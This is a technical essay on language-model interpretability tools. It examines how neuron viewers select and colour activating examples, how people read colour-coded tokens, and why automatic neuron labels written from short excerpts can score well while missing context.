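Neuron 31.9634, in OLMo's final layer, has output weights that point towards the word "again". Its gate and in weights both point the other way, so the gate and in values should be high when "again" is an unlikely next word. In 67.7% of cases, however, the gate value is positive and the in value is negative, which makes the activation negative and pushes the model away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two values to have the same sign most of the time, because the two sets of input weights are so similar.

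The strongest examples of this common combination share a subtle pattern. The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the neuron may be preventing the model from choosing "again" in its place. The both-positive examples have no visible pattern. The strongest is on "door", followed by "often", and the second strongest is on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body".

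The clear pattern is in the both-negative case, which makes up 17.34% of the total. In its strongest examples, "again" is often the next word or at least a plausible one, and many of the peaks are on "once". The negative gate indicates that "again" is already likely, and the neuron makes it more likely.

A conventional viewer would not show these examples. The largest both-negative activation is 1.58, compared with 3.48 in the both-positive case and −5.12 in the most common case. Swish never goes below −0.28, so a both-negative activation of 1.58 requires an *in* value of about −5.7 or lower, and an activation of 3.48 would require about −12.5 or lower.

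This is a good argument for separate lists, but weaker evidence about what the neuron mostly does. The both-negative case covers about 3.5 million tokens and the page shows only the 16 strongest, so the pattern could be much rarer among the rest. It's also unclear how much such small activations affect the model's choice of words. Setting them to zero and measuring how far the probability of "again" falls would help settle that.

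The neuron may also be unusual. In many of their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze found that activations reached much further from zero on one side than on the other, and that the stronger side was often easier to interpret. An ordinary list would work well enough for such neurons if it covered that side.

The sign of a neuron's activations depends partly on convention. Reversing the signs of the in weights and the output weights reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged. The 2025 paper uses the opposite signs for this neuron, so the "meanwhile" cases are positive there and the "again" cases are weakly negative. A viewer that showed only positive activations would show "meanwhile" and "instead" under the paper's convention, and "door" and "volcanoes" under the opposite one.

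### Lists for both signs, and lists by range

Listing a neuron's most positive and most negative passages separately can change how a reader interprets it, even if the reader ignores the gate. Choi and colleagues give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative passages mention Portland, Puget Sound and Kent in Washington state. Its most positive passages include east coast beers, ski routes in the eastern Sierra and a timestamp in US Eastern time. A reader who saw only the negative passages would probably describe a neuron for places in the Pacific Northwest, but with both lists it looks more like a scale from west to east.

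Neuronpedia's dashboards for the weight-sparse Python model also put the two lists side by side, each with its own automatic label. In the example from Lin and colleagues, the positive list is about the keyword "for" and the negative list is about the function "sorted". But two lists wouldn't be enough for OLMo's "again" neuron, because the positive list would combine the both-positive and both-negative cases, and the larger activations would displace the smaller ones.

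OpenAI's Transformer Debugger is a set of tools for small models such as GPT-2 Small. According to Gerstner and Schütze, its neuron viewer shows examples from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1% or the bottom 50%. In a corpus of 20 million tokens, the top 0.1% would be 20,000 tokens, so a sample from that range shows what a strong response normally looks like, not just the few highest activations found in a top list.

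*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Above an activation of 5, the neuron responds almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", but many other texts produce activations up to 5. A reader who sees only the top passages will think that the neuron detects only examples. A few passages with activations between 2 and 4 would correct this mistake.

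Thompson and colleagues explored this neuron with a program that generates short texts. The program replaces tokens, keeps changes that raise the neuron's activation and penalizes unlikely text. With it, they found that the neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which might take a very large corpus to discover. Like Nanda, they warn that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not be typical. Choi and colleagues note that some of the model behaviours they want to explain depend on weaker activations.

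Sampling by activation range can't replace separate lists for each combination of signs. A sample of the "again" neuron's activations between 1 and 1.6 could contain "once again", but it would also contain cases of the same size where both signs are positive. A reader might easily dismiss the mixture as noise. Sampling several ranges within each combination would be better, but it would make the pages even longer.

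### What max-pooling favours

Under max-pooling, a text with a single activation of 9 outranks one with 300 activations of 8.9. Max-pooling also favours long texts. If each token independently has a probability *p* of passing some threshold, the chance that a text of *n* tokens passes it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001, this is 6% for a text of 64 tokens and 64% for a text of 1,024. The longer text is sixteen times as long but only about ten times as likely to pass, because it sometimes contains more than one success and needs only one. At the much higher thresholds for entering a top list, a text rarely contains more than one success, so the longer text is close to sixteen times as likely to pass.

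GLUScope's texts vary in length, so long ones such as articles and manuals will probably take up more of its lists than their share of the 45,734 texts, and short ones such as forum posts and notices will take up less. The bias doesn't affect viewers that split text into pieces of equal length. It's also smaller than the formula predicts when a neuron's activations come in long runs. For example, if a neuron stays high through a whole French text and at zero through an English one, the length of the English text hardly affects its rank.

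A public collection of examples for Llama-3-8B ranks 128-token pieces of text by a neuron's activation at the 96th token, instead of max-pooling. The pieces are 4 million random samples from educational web pages. For each neuron, the collection keeps the 32 highest-ranked pieces, trimmed to 64 tokens with the ranked token near the middle.

Every ranked token in this collection has exactly 95 tokens before it. Repeating a pattern does not raise a piece's rank, and no token ranks low just because it came early in its piece. But the snippets show only 32 of those 95 tokens, so a cue 50 tokens back would affect the ranking without appearing in the snippet. The neuron may also fire more strongly on other tokens in the snippet, since their activations don't count toward the ranking.

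This method also wastes most of the tokens the model processes, since only 4 million of the 512 million can enter the ranking. If a pattern occurs once in 10 million tokens, there is a 67% chance that it never falls on the 96th token of a piece. Max-pooling over the same pieces would have included all 512 million tokens.

### Sixty-four entries for "Tri"

For some neurons, ranking passages makes no sense because the top activations are all equal. Thompson and colleagues' examples for Pythia-12B are the top 64 passages for each neuron from 500 million tokens of the Pile, each 16 tokens long. For the first neuron in the first layer, all 64 passages peak on the token "Tri" with an activation of 2.478516.

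The surrounding texts have little in common. "Tri" begins the last word of "Boat Trips", "Balti Triangle" and "Arc de Triomphe". Other entries come from articles about jazz trios and from program code. The next neuron behaves the same way with "Kn". Its entries include Knightsbridge and the knapsack problem, and the activation is 2.839844 each time.

Every "Tri" produces the same activation, whatever comes before it, because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel on the same input. In the first layer, that input contains only the current token. It doesn't include the token's position, which Pythia uses only in the attention block. In most transformers, the attention block runs first, so the MLP block receives a state that already includes information from earlier tokens.

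Because the 64 scores are equal, activation alone can't determine which examples appear. Many of the early entries for both neurons seem to come from travel guides to Britain, with opening hours and prices in pounds. The program probably kept the first examples it found. A reader who noticed the boat trips in Plymouth and the curry houses in Birmingham might conclude that the first neuron has something to do with British tourism, but the pattern reflects the order of the corpus.

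A table of the activation for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would describe such a neuron completely, and computing it would take far less work than searching the Pile. All 64 entries in the top list show the same token, the one with the highest activation. Allowing only one entry per peak token would at least show the 64 tokens with the highest activations.

Neurons in later layers depend on earlier text, so 16 tokens may be too few for them. The peak activations fall anywhere from the first token to the last, which suggests the tool cut the corpus into 16-token pieces before ranking them. If the model processed each piece separately, a token had an average of 7.5 tokens before it.

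Thompson and colleagues also looked at which tokens mattered in three of their 12-token texts. The neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended on earlier ones as well. Three neurons are a very small sample, but the result agrees with Foote and colleagues' finding that neurons in later layers depend on more context. The short examples are probably most reliable for the early layers.

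### Copies, and what disappears with them

GLUScope includes each text at most once per list, which stops a single document from filling the list but not a passage that many documents share. If 40 files begin with the same licence notice, the tokens up to any word in the notice are identical, so the neuron's activation on that word is the same in all 40. If that is the neuron's highest activation, the notice fills all 16 places. A notice at the bottom of a page follows different text each time, so its activations may vary, but it can still fill most of the list.

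An extreme case is the marker that GLUScope's tokenizer puts at the start of every text. Nothing comes before the marker, so a given neuron has the same activation on it in all 45,734 texts. Unless the tool skips the marker, a neuron that activates most strongly on it will have 16 arbitrary examples, each consisting of the marker and the first two tokens of a text.

A tool can drop exact copies by comparing the excerpts, but documents often contain slightly altered versions of the same text. For instance, the two rewritings of "at once" would count as different passages, although they probably have the same source. A looser comparison would remove such duplicates, but it might also discard passages that differ only in the word that matters.

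Allowing only one entry per peak token is useful for the "Tri" neuron but harmful for others. Nanda's craft-blog neuron peaks on "the", so the rule would leave readers with a single comment and nothing to compare it with.

Every way of removing repeats also hides how often a pattern occurs. A licence notice that appears in 5,000 documents takes up one line, and so does a sentence that appears once. The reader can't tell whether most of the neuron's activations come from licence notices. The limit of one entry per text also hides how often the neuron activates strongly within a text, because a text with one strong activation and a text with 300 both get one entry.

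Viewers could keep the shorter list and print the number of similar passages beside each entry. GLUScope's frequency table does this for the four combinations of signs, but not for patterns within them, so a reader can see that 17.34% of the "again" neuron's activations are both-negative, but not how many of those come before "again". Researchers can partly make up for this by using the published data, which include the source of each example, to look up the whole document and search the corpus for copies. Gerstner and Schütze plan to add these source references to the pages.

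## What the colours on the tokens mean

The colours show where a unit fires, not which words made it fire. In the French interview, *mais* would be dark and *entretien* would have no colour, even if the page showed the whole document. A viewer could colour words by their influence on the unit instead, which would highlight *entretien*, but this takes far more computation.

### One activation, three shades

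The simplest colour scale divides the activation by a reference value:

shade = *a* / reference

A shade of 0 is blank and a shade of 1 is full colour. Suppose a unit's activation peaks at 2 in an excerpt and at 10 across the whole corpus. The excerpt's peak gets a shade of 1 if the viewer divides activations by the excerpt's maximum, and 0.2 if it divides them by the corpus maximum.

| Reference | Value | Shade |
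|---|---|---|
| The excerpt's maximum | 2 | 1 |
| The unit's maximum over the corpus | 10 | 0.2 |
| A fixed number, such as 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

Dividing each activation by the excerpt's maximum gives every excerpt a fully coloured token, even when the unit barely responds. This makes the peak easy to find, but a peak activation of 2 in one excerpt looks the same as a peak of 10 in another.

Dividing by the corpus maximum makes excerpts comparable, but that maximum depends on a single token. If one odd string had an activation of 50, an activation of 10 would get a shade of only 0.2, and an activation of 2 would get 0.04, which most people would see as white.

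A fixed number also lets readers compare different units, though no single number suits them all. With a reference of 4, a unit that often reaches 20 would be solid red in many places, while one that never exceeds 0.5 would be faintly pink at most.

On an ordinary top list, the first two references give nearly the same shades, because every peak is close to the maximum. One Neuronpedia feature for colour words has activations of 19.79 on "red", 18.49 on "green" and 18.37 on another "red". If 19.79 is the corpus maximum, the other two get shades of 0.93. The choice of reference matters more for samples of weaker activations and for text that readers type in. Someone testing the craft-blog neuron might try "I love the" in a film review and in a craft comment. If the tool scales each text to its own maximum, " the" could be equally red in both, even if its activation is 1 in one text and 8 in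 the other.

### Negative values and thresholds

A one-colour scale also needs a rule for activations below zero. Clipping treats them as zero and leaves the token blank. This loses no information for SAE features, whose activations are never negative, but many other quantities can be negative. On a page of data from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, one direction has an activation of −7.53 on the token "4" and 13.2 on the token "66". Clipping would make "4" look the same as a token with zero activation. A two-colour scale, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones, would give "4" a blue shade of 7.53/13.2 = 0.57.

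Treescope's *text_on_color*, a general function for printing text on a coloured background, uses two colours by default and a range of −1 to 1. This suits numbers that have already been rescaled. Raw activations like Apollo's would put both tokens far outside the range, and 13.2 would probably look no stronger than 1.

Some scales also leave tokens below a threshold blank. This reduces clutter, but it can make a context neuron look like a word detector. Suppose a neuron stays at 6 throughout a French passage and reaches 8 on one comma. Dividing by 8 gives shades of 0.75 and 1, so the whole passage is coloured and the reader can see that the neuron responds to all of it. With a threshold of 7, only the comma is coloured. Stretching the scale so that 6 is blank and 8 is full colour has the same effect.

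### The rules in the viewers

The interactive Neuroscope's rule is easy to check, because its code is short:

shade = (*a* − minimum) / maximum

The background goes from light grey at 0 to red at 1. In a version for GPT-2 Small, the minimum defaults to 0 and the maximum to 4, and the user can change both. With these defaults, an activation of 2 gets half the full colour, and an activation of 9 looks the same as one of 4.

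If the colouring function receives no limits, it uses the lowest and highest activations in the text. The formula then gives odd results because it divides by the maximum instead of the difference between the two. In the French passage above, the comma would get (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25, so the strongest token would be pale pink and the rest blank. Setting the minimum to 0 fixes this. The tool prints its limits above the text, so an attentive user can notice the problem.

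GLUScope colours tokens with TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis* library. The library's introductory example gives one token a value of 0.123 and another a value of −0.226, so the library accepts both positive and negative values, but the introduction doesn't explain how it converts values to shades.

Gerstner and Schütze add their own rule of colouring only the tokens with the list's combination of signs. A blank token on GLUScope can therefore have a large activation. In the both-negative list for the "again" neuron, a token with an activation of −5.12 would be blank, because its gate value is positive. Readers can hover over a token to see the exact values.

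It's unclear which reference Neuronpedia uses, but its pages show the peak token and its activation beside each excerpt. In any viewer that shows activation values, comparing them is safer than comparing shades.

### How people read coloured words

Even when the scale is clear, people don't read shades as if they were numbers. The best evidence comes from Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They studied explanations that shade a word darker the more it mattered to a model's decision. They didn't study neuron pages, so applying their results to those pages is an inference.

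In the main study, 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from English online reviews, with every word in some shade of red. The model's supposed task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative. The crowdworkers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random and different for each person. If people simply read the colours, only the shade should have consistently affected the 7,500 ratings.

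Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each factor its own curve, adds up the curves to get a score on a continuous scale, and divides that scale into the seven ratings. The shade had by far the largest effect, but several factors that should have been irrelevant also affected the ratings.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise may be purely visual, since a longer word has a larger red box behind it. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and so did words that were lighter than others in their sentence. Ratings also rose gradually during the session.

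Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word would have been to them. Their comments suggest this too. One participant gave a coloured full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". Another decided from a surname's very pale colour that the model probably hadn't noticed it.

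Two more studies tested whether these effects were specific to the first set-up. One had 25 German speakers rate words in a fact-checking task. The other had 60 people rate English reviews shaded using integrated gradients, a common method for estimating how much each word influenced a model's output. Apart from the shade, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Sentence length, the order of the sentences and the rank of the shade each had a significant effect in two of the three.

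The effect of word length is hard to express as a single number because it is a curve, but it covers a much narrower range than the effect of the shade. In the German study, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its score on the continuous scale by 1.91, though this figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96. A capital first letter raised the score by 0.41. Neighbouring ratings are 1.3 to 2.1 apart on that scale, so full capitals raised the rating by about one point out of seven, and an initial capital by about a quarter of a point.

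### Bars and corrected colours

The 60 participants in the third study also tried two other displays. One was a bar chart, which gives every word's bar the same space regardless of the word's length. For the other, a program used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made their colours lighter or darker to compensate.

The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours removed the upward drift over the session, but replaced the original word-length bias with a different one. Neither display removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to their neighbours, because a bar has a visible top and bottom to measure against. However, the effect of rank remained.

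In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 100 people rate words in Wikipedia sentences to test, for example, whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" seems. When the shades were random, a word on the left that belonged to the same phrase pulled the rating towards its own shade, while unrelated neighbours pushed it away.

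The details may not be reliable. Two of the neighbour effects were only just significant (*p* = 0.038 and 0.049). In a second experiment, with shades from the attribution method SHAP, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. It seems fairly safe to conclude that neighbours matter, but not that the effect comes from a particular side. The word-length effect appeared again in both experiments.

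### What may carry over to neuron pages

The participants were laypeople who rated one word in one sentence. A researcher using a neuron page compares a dozen or more passages, knows what an activation is and can check the numbers, so the distortions may well be smaller for researchers. The SoLU experiment had people read neurons' top snippets, but it compared models, not ways of colouring the text.

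The size of the coloured area could affect how anyone reads a neuron page. Context neurons often activate most strongly on a comma or " the", which are small and easy to dismiss. If people discount a red full stop because they can't see why it would matter, they may also skip a dark comma and focus on a longer, paler and more interesting word nearby.

The effect of rank suggests that scaling shades to the corpus maximum may help less than one would hope. A token with a shade of 0.2 looks faint beside one with a shade of 1, but it is still the darkest token in an otherwise blank excerpt. A reader who judges shades relative to their surroundings may therefore treat it as a strong response.

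A more serious mistake is to read a neuron page like the displays that Schuff and colleagues tested, where an uncoloured word hardly mattered to the model. A reader used to that convention could see no colour on *entretien* and conclude that it had no effect on the unit. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same passages, mark the driving context for only one group, and ask both to predict where the unit will fire in new texts.

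### Colouring words by their influence

Thompson and colleagues tried a display that does show which words matter. For each position in a short text, their program finds 32 candidate replacement tokens, puts each one in and records the unit's activation. If *a* is the original activation, the display shows two numbers for each position:

colour = *a* − (the lowest activation with any of the replacements)

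bar height = *a* − (the highest activation with any of the replacements)

A dark token is one where at least one replacement lowered the activation a lot. A tall bar means that every replacement the program tried did so, and the unit therefore needs that exact token or something the program didn't try. The table applies this to the French interview, with invented numbers.

| Token replaced | Lowest activation | Highest activation | Colour | Bar height |
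|---|---|---|---|---|
| *entretien* | 1 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| *mais* | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| An ordinary word between them | 8.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0 |

*Entretien* is now nearly as dark as *mais*, although the unit never fires on it. The bar for *entretien* is short because one of the replacements, perhaps *interview*, works almost as well. A reader can conclude that the unit needs some word for an interview early in the text, followed by the specific word *mais* ("but").

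Thompson and colleagues pick the candidate replacements with the same gradient calculation that their text-generating program uses to look for higher activations, so they are probably better than average at keeping the activation up. The colour may therefore understate how much a random word would lower it. This makes a tall bar more convincing, since even promising replacements failed to keep the activation up.

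Their texts were only 12 tokens long, so each took 12 × 32 = 384 runs of the model. For the French document, the program would have to test all 700 tokens up to *mais*, which would take 22,400 runs for one passage. Testing a whole dashboard this way would be impractical. With twelve passages for each of the 131,072 features in the Gemma 2 autoencoder, and peaks halfway through the 128-token texts on average, it would take about 3.2 billion runs, compared with 24,576 for the dashboard itself. Each run could stop at the unit's layer and reuse stored results for the text before the replacement, but the difference would still be enormous.

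A viewer could reasonably do the calculation for one passage when a reader asks for it. It could also save compute by starting with a search that replaces half of the earlier text, keeps whichever half matters and divides it again. If there is only one cue, about ten rounds would be enough to find *entretien* among 699 tokens. Neuronpedia's displays of attention sources take even less compute, but they only work for units built from attention.

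Like the padding test in *Neuron to Graph*, this display misses cues when either of two cues would be enough on its own. Context neurons are also hard to show this way. If ten British words each contribute a tenth of a neuron's response, the display will show ten pale words, and people may treat them as blank, as the participant with the surname did. Replacing all ten at once would show their combined effect, but readers have to suspect those words before they can test them.

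Readers could also very easily misread a page that used red for both activation and influence. Shading words for activation and underlining the influential ones would avoid that. *Entretien* would then be underlined but not shaded.

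## Automatic labels written from short excerpts

Many visitors to a neuron page read its automatic label first, and people who search for units by topic may see only the label. A language model writes the label from a separate set of excerpts, often shorter than those on the page. It can therefore miss context that a patient reader would find on the page, and the usual way of scoring labels rarely reveals the omission.

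### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in May 2023, using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. GPT-2 XL processed 60,000 random excerpts from its training text, each 64 tokens long (about 50 English words). For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations, listed as tokens with their activations, and wrote a short description. A model that writes these descriptions is called the explainer.

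A second model, the simulator, tests the label. It receives the label and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless label.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that the labels for over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but said most of those neurons were not very interesting. Labels written by humans were still better than GPT-4's.

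In this set-up, each excerpt given to the explainer contained all the text that GPT-2 XL had read. The French unit would reach 9 only if *entretien* came at most 63 tokens before *mais*, in which case GPT-4 would see both words. It might have written "*mais* soon after *entretien*", which identifies the right words but misstates the distance between them.

Much longer excerpts wouldn't have fitted in the prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, the list format takes about four times as many tokens as the text. The average prompt, which also contained worked examples, was 2,338 tokens long. Most of the models they used could take only about 4,096. Five passages as long as Neuroscope's would have needed about 20,000 tokens in this format.

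Lee and colleagues tried printing the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. This cut the prompt to 959 tokens. The change raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but made almost no difference with GPT-4. They suggested using the saved space for more or longer excerpts, but didn't test either.

OpenAI's researchers, in their list of contributions, credit Steven Bills with finding context-sensitive neurons and Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were too broad. They also warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the labels describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it.

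### How an incomplete label scores well

Suppose a tool runs the model on whole documents but gives the explainer and the simulator only the 64 tokens around each peak. The French unit reaches 9 in five interviews, but all five excerpts omit the heading. The explainer writes the label "the French word *mais*", and the simulator then predicts 10 on every *mais* and 0 on everything else.

OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If none of the random excerpts contains *mais*, the French label gets a perfect 1. The label is wrong about every *mais* in novels and tax forms, but the score doesn't reflect this because the test includes no such excerpts.

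A random excerpt could expose the mistake, because the neuron's activation on *mais* in a novel is only 1. But if one excerpt in 100 contains the word, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Even with one such excerpt, the score would fall only to 0.93, because the five strong cases outweigh the failure.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same argument using the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". They also checked 300 of the OpenAI labels that scored at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, have labels that score this high. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit it, and a corpus search found other sentences on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of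 the sentences where their labels predicted they would, and the labels accounted for only 50% of the firings.

Within this group, labels with higher OpenAI scores did no better (the correlation was −0.1). But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range can hide a real relationship, so the low precision is the more serious result.

Some of those failures may come from missing context. One neuron, labeled "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence that apparently began with it. The neuron may not respond to Thursdays at all, or it may fire on a day only when other text comes before it or when the token begins with a space.

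In 2023, when Neuronpedia was still a game in which players explained neurons, Johnny Lin complained that the scoring of explanations often ignored the context of tokens. If a neuron's top passages contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label should be "cat with a color before it", but Lin found that "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

For example, suppose the neuron has an activation of 10 on "cat" in each of the five top excerpts and zero on all other tokens. With the shorter label, the simulator predicts exactly these activations, and the label scores 1. With the longer label, the simulator may also predict an activation of, say, 5 on each colour word, such as "blue" or "white". The score then falls to 0.89, although the longer label is more accurate. None of the ten excerpts contains a cat without a colour, so excluding such cats does not raise the longer label's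 score.

Another reason for caution is that, in many settings, the scores failed to distinguish SAEs trained on a normal model from SAEs trained on one with random weights (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). This may be partly because labels that name a single word could score well on the random model too. That model hasn't learned what an interview is, but its internal state still depends on the current token.

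### What explainers receive now

Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* offers OpenAI's method with newer explainers. *np_max-act*, which Neuronpedia developed, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak and marks the peak token. Many dashboards use texts of 128 tokens, so a person who expands one can read about five times as much text as the explainer received. If the 24 tokens are centred on the peak, a reader could see a cue 30 tokens before it that the explainer never received.

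The table compares this with three other set-ups. The excerpt is the part of the run window that the explainer received.

| Units | Run window | Excerpt | Examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons, 2023 | 64 tokens | 64 tokens | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, 2024 | 95 tokens | 95 tokens | 10 to 20 |
| Typical Neuronpedia feature | 128 tokens | 24 tokens | Varies |
| Gemma 2 9B features, 2025 | 256 tokens | 32 tokens | 40 |

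The 2024 row comes from Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation. Their 95 tokens include the chat header. As at OpenAI, the explainer received all the text the model had processed, so the only distant context the method can miss is text the model never processed. Neuronpedia's method can also miss context that the model processed.

Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score on 20 top passages and 5 random ones. This works well when the pattern is in the tokens. For one neuron, the label "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The chosen labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written labels.

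But picking the best of 25 doesn't help with context missing from all the excerpts. It may even do harm, because a correct guess about the wider setting doesn't make a label more likely to be picked, and that label could easily lose to a plain description of the highlighted word.

Neuronpedia's method also requires short labels, which leave little room for context. Recent examples include "office", "many" and "cute". Three features in layers 19, 23 and 27 of Llama 3.1 8B have the label "cute". A reader can't tell from the labels whether the features represent the same thing or whether each one activates only in a different context.

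Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* also gives the explainer the ten tokens that the unit promotes most strongly. These can help it find a label when the peaks alone look meaningless. On one Neuronpedia page that includes the explainer's reasoning, the peaks fall on fragments such as "wydd" and "achta". The promoted tokens include "Gael" and "Ireland", and the passages mention Welsh, Breton and Irish, so the explainer labeled the unit as Celtic languages and cultures.

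For another unit, Neuronpedia also gave the explainer a list of the tokens that came just after the peaks. One peak was on "Silence" in *The Silence of the Lambs*, and the explainer described the unit as detecting the beginnings of famous titles. The words after a peak help a reader recognize a title, and the unit promotes "of". One candidate label, "title beginnings and following words", mixes what the unit responds to with what comes next.

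Explainers can also produce different labels from the same passages. One feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B has sample text containing "non-consecutively" in a sentence about a study population. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the feature "con", after the token, while GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech", after the surrounding text. "Con" seems more likely for such an early layer, but a better test would be to run the model on "con" in a recipe and see whether the feature activates.

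Some labels identify no clear pattern. For example, one feature on Neuronpedia is labeled "seemingly random tokens in running text". That may be accurate, but a unit that depends on a heading outside the excerpt, or on the subject of a whole passage, could easily get the same label.

### Longer excerpts and weaker examples

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2024) reports the fullest tests of what to give an explainer. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. The activating tokens could be anywhere in an excerpt, so some of these tokens had almost no text before them.

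Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced scores that need less, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model receives the label and several unmarked excerpts, and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the label. Half of the test excerpts activate the feature, some weakly and some strongly. Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

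A label that identifies the right tokens but not their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. One feature often fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could easily match the label to the marked verb in fuzzing, but detection has no marks, and almost any sentence seemed to contain such a verb.

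Detection would still miss the mistake in the French example, because every activating excerpt contains *mais* and almost no random excerpt does. The label "the French word *mais*" would score nearly 1 on both tests. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random non-activating examples can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a specific context. Neuronpedia's version of the fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, has the same weakness because it marks random tokens in the non-activating texts. A much better test would include passages where *mais* occurs and the unit barely activates.

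Paulo and colleagues compared excerpts of 16, 32 and 64 tokens and concluded that length made no significant difference. The median fuzzing scores were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.74, and the median detection scores were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.70. If anything, the longest excerpts scored slightly lower, perhaps because they contained more irrelevant text.

This is reasonable evidence that 32 tokens are enough for a typical feature, but weak evidence about the exceptions. A median hardly changes if one feature in twenty improves a lot, and earlier text can greatly improve the explanation of a single part of a model, as it did for the rule describing the Python quotation-mark weight. The longest excerpt was also only 64 tokens, and the random test examples favour labels that just name a token. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on features active over longer contexts, and left those for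 future work.

They also measured how the run window affects which features fire. About 15% of the features in their largest Gemma autoencoder stayed at zero throughout 10 million tokens when the texts were 256 tokens long, compared with 5% when they were 1,024 tokens long, the length used in training. The difference is about 13,000 of the 131,072 features in each layer's autoencoder, and an explainer would have had no examples of these from the shorter texts. However, only 1% stayed at zero on 256-token texts from the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data. Most of these features can therefore fire without a long context in a suitable corpus.

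Cost is one reason for short excerpts. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200, and said that longer excerpts would require fewer examples or a more powerful explainer. If the price were proportional to excerpt length, using 1,024 tokens instead of 32 would raise it to $6,400 per million features, or about $840 for an autoencoder with 131,072 features. That seems affordable for a second attempt at features with poor labels, though an explainer might still miss one relevant word among 40,000 tokens.

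The choice of examples affected the scores more visibly than their length did. Labels based only on the top examples had median scores of 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.72 for detection. Using examples from across the whole range of activations raised these to 0.77 and 0.74. The better choice depends on the feature, as two features show.

| Feature | Examples used | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
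| Buffers | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explainer described the first feature from its top examples as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and the new label included them. The first label was too narrow, since the feature apparently responds partly to spelling.

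For the second feature, the explainer produced a clear label from the top examples, about food and often leftovers. From the wider sample, it produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and this label did little better than guessing. The weaker activations may well have fallen on ordinary words in passages about food. If so, the explainer made the same mistake as a person who looks at the shaded "the" and ignores the subject of the text.

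Asking the explainer to pay attention to context doesn't seem to help much. The research group EleutherAI had it list activating and contextual tokens before writing a label, hoping to capture how they relate. In the published tests, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 with this kind of step-by-step reasoning, and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73.

### Specialised explainers and several labels per neuron

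A vague label can also result from the explainer's instructions. When Lin and colleagues labeled the weight-sparse Python model in April 2026, the existing explainers produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which fit every neuron in the model. They wrote an explainer for Python code, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

Those labels are more useful for telling neurons apart. But Lin and colleagues gave no scores for them, and the simplified Python dataset may partly explain the improvement. A specific label can also be wrong where a vague one like "snippets of code" would still be true. If the neuron fires only on loops inside a function defined 50 lines earlier, "for loop and its iterable" is still incomplete.

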